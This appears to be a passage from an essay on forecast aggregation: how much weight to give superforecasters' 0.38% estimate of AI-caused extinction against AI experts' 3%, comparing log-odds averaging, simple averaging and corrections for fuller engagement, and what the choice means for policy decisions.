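In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Scott Alexander warned more generally that telling people to ignore a view because its holders are biased tends to be unproductive, since everyone is biased all the time. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne 2015) argues that people often lack good enough reasons to dismiss those who disagree with them as biased, and so should often be less confident in their own views. It calls for principled methods of assessing bias in others and in ourselves. In this dispute, that would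 at least mean asking the same questions about both groups, including how people came to join them and what feedback they have had.

### Giving the superforecasters less weight

Someone who decides that the superforecasters deserve less trust can reweight the two groups' estimates, averaging them with less weight on the superforecasters'. A common way to average small probabilities is to average their log-odds, the logarithms of the odds.

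A probability of 0.38% is the same as odds of 262 to 1 against, and 3% is about 32 to 1 against. To give them equal weight, multiply 262 by 32 and take the square root, which gives about 92 to 1 against, or 1.1%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. For unequal weights, where *w* is the superforecasters' share:

log-odds of the result = *w* × log-odds of 0.38% + (1 − *w*) × log-odds of 3%

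With natural logarithms, the log-odds are −5.57 for 0.38% and −3.48 for 3%. If *w* is 75%, their weighted average is −5.05, which is about 155 to 1 against, or 0.6%. The table also shows the average of the percentages themselves, with the same weights.

| Superforecasters' weight | Average in log-odds | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 75% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
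| 25% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 0% | 3% | 3% |

If every person counted equally, the superforecasters would get about 75% of the weight, because 88 of them answered the question and only 29 AI experts did. Compared with that, weighting the two groups equally already discounts the superforecasters. If the superforecasters as a group counted half as much as the experts, the estimate would be 1.5%.

No study has measured how much weight the superforecasters should get, and Elga deliberately leaves open how far to trust any particular adviser. The two groups were equally accurate on the resolved XPT questions, which is a reason to start by giving each a weight of 50%. But the experts forecast AI benchmarks better, which is a reason to give the superforecasters less. On a cautious reading, the benchmark results favor the experts by about 3 to 1. If that ratio applied in full to extinction, the superforecasters'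 weight would be 25% and the combined estimate would be 1.8%. That is generous to the critics, because forecasting benchmark scores is a different task from forecasting extinction.

Reweighting can't produce more than 3%, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. Even to reach 3%, a critic would have to give no weight to the forecasts of 88 people with proven records. If she thinks the risk is 20%, she needs other support, such as her own reading of the arguments. She is entitled to use that reading, and Christensen thinks that a third party should weigh the original evidence as well as other people's opinions of it. But she would then be relying on the arguments for AI risk, and the superforecasters' lack of engagement would not strengthen them.

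Someone might instead discount both groups, as McCluskey's account of the XPT suggests. If she trusts each group half as much as before, their relative weights stay the same and the average is still 1.1%, but she should expect it to be further from the truth. At first she might have thought that the odds behind the 1.1% could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of about 0.4% to 3%. After discounting both groups, she might allow for a factor of ten, which gives a range of about 0.1% to 10%.

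### Estimating what they would say after fuller engagement

The other remedy is to correct the superforecasters' 0.38%, replacing it with an estimate of what they would have said if they had engaged fully.

Elga describes a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain because she doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. You have no reason to doubt her skill, so you should ask what she would say if she knew. Elga calls this treating her as a "guru", because you defer to her judgment but not to her limited information. It therefore makes sense for critics who respect the superforecasters' skill, and think they just hadn't seen the arguments, to correct the estimates to what the superforecasters would have said if they had. Giving the estimates less weight makes more sense for critics who think the superforecasters were careless, or that their skill doesn't extend to questions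 like this one.

Correction also has to satisfy Independence. A critic can't imagine a well-informed superforecaster who answers 10%, since that would be the critic's own opinion again. The critic needs to see what real superforecasters say after engaging more with the arguments. In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2 after about 80 hours of work. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by 1.2 gives about 0.46%. Averaging this equally with the experts' 3% in log-odds gives 1.2%, compared with 1.1% before the correction.

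The factor is partly suited to this purpose because the skeptics had already taken part in the XPT, so it measures the effect of engagement beyond what the XPT's superforecasters had. But it may not apply to superforecasters in general, because FRI chose the skeptics for their low estimates and asked them about existential catastrophe rather than extinction.

The factor is also sensitive to how the skeptics' change is measured. Their mean fell, so a correction based on it would lower the superforecasters' estimate to 0.32%. Even with the medians, the result depends on whether the change is applied as a ratio or a difference. The skeptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points, and adding that to 0.38% gives only 0.40%.

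Good Judgment's reviewers of Carlsmith's report raised their direct estimate by a larger factor, from 0.3% to 1%. The same factor would raise 0.38% to about 1.3%, but engagement may explain only part of the reviewers' increase. A correction would need a factor of about eight to reach the experts' 3%, and no group of superforecasters has raised its estimate by nearly that much.

Correcting the superforecasters' estimate, unlike giving it less weight, can produce a figure above the 3% that the XPT's experts gave. If superforecasters who had studied alignment for a year typically answered 10%, the corrected estimate would be 10%. So a critic who believes that superforecasters missed a risk well above 3% because they engaged poorly with the arguments needs a correction and the evidence to support it. Correcting the estimate for lack of exposure and then also reducing its weight for the same reason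 would count the problem twice.

### How the averaging method changes the answer

With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 1.7%, while averaging the log-odds gives 1.1%. The choice of method therefore changes the result as much as a substantial discount would. The log-odds average would reach 1.7% only if the superforecasters' weight fell from 50% to 28%.

The better method depends on how the two estimates relate. If you think one group is exactly right but have no idea which, you should give 0.38% and 3% equal weight, so your own probability should be their simple average. If you think each group has noticed something the other missed, averaging the log-odds makes more sense. With that method, if both groups learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of a simple average. Averaging log-odds has also done somewhat better in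 large comparisons on resolved questions, but that is weak support for using it on risks this small.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average with the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell which to trust. A simple average gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. The gap can be far larger. If one engineer says that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another says one in a trillion, a simple average gives 25%. Averaging the log odds gives about one in a million, but few people would cross that bridge.

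The simple average has the opposite weakness, because it hardly responds to differences between small numbers. If the superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI at zero, the simple average would still have been 1.5%. Correcting their estimate from 0.38% to 0.46% raises the average by only 0.04 percentage points.

The method also matters for someone who has discounted both groups. If she thinks 0.1%, 1.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right and takes a simple average, she gets 3.7%, which is higher than either group's median, without any new evidence of danger. The average is this high because 10% is about nine percentage points above 1.1% while 0.1% is only one below it, even though both differ from 1.1% by a factor of about ten in odds.

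### When the discount matters for a decision

Someone who already finds a 0.38% chance of extinction unacceptable can act without first deciding how much to discount the superforecasters' estimates. With about eight billion people alive today, 0.38% is an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and every other figure in the table is higher. The discount affects how much more to do, because a measure that removes a tenth of the risk saves about eight times as many lives in expectation if the risk is 3% than if it is 0.38%.

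The size of the discount can also determine whether a policy with serious drawbacks is worthwhile. For example, a delay to AI development might halve the risk of extinction but have drawbacks that a decision-maker considers as bad as a 0.5% chance of extinction. She would then favor the delay only if the risk without it is above 1%. She would reject it at 0.46% or 0.6%, and accept it at 1.7% or 3%. At 1.1% she would narrowly accept it, but giving the superforecasters slightly more weight would reverse her decision.
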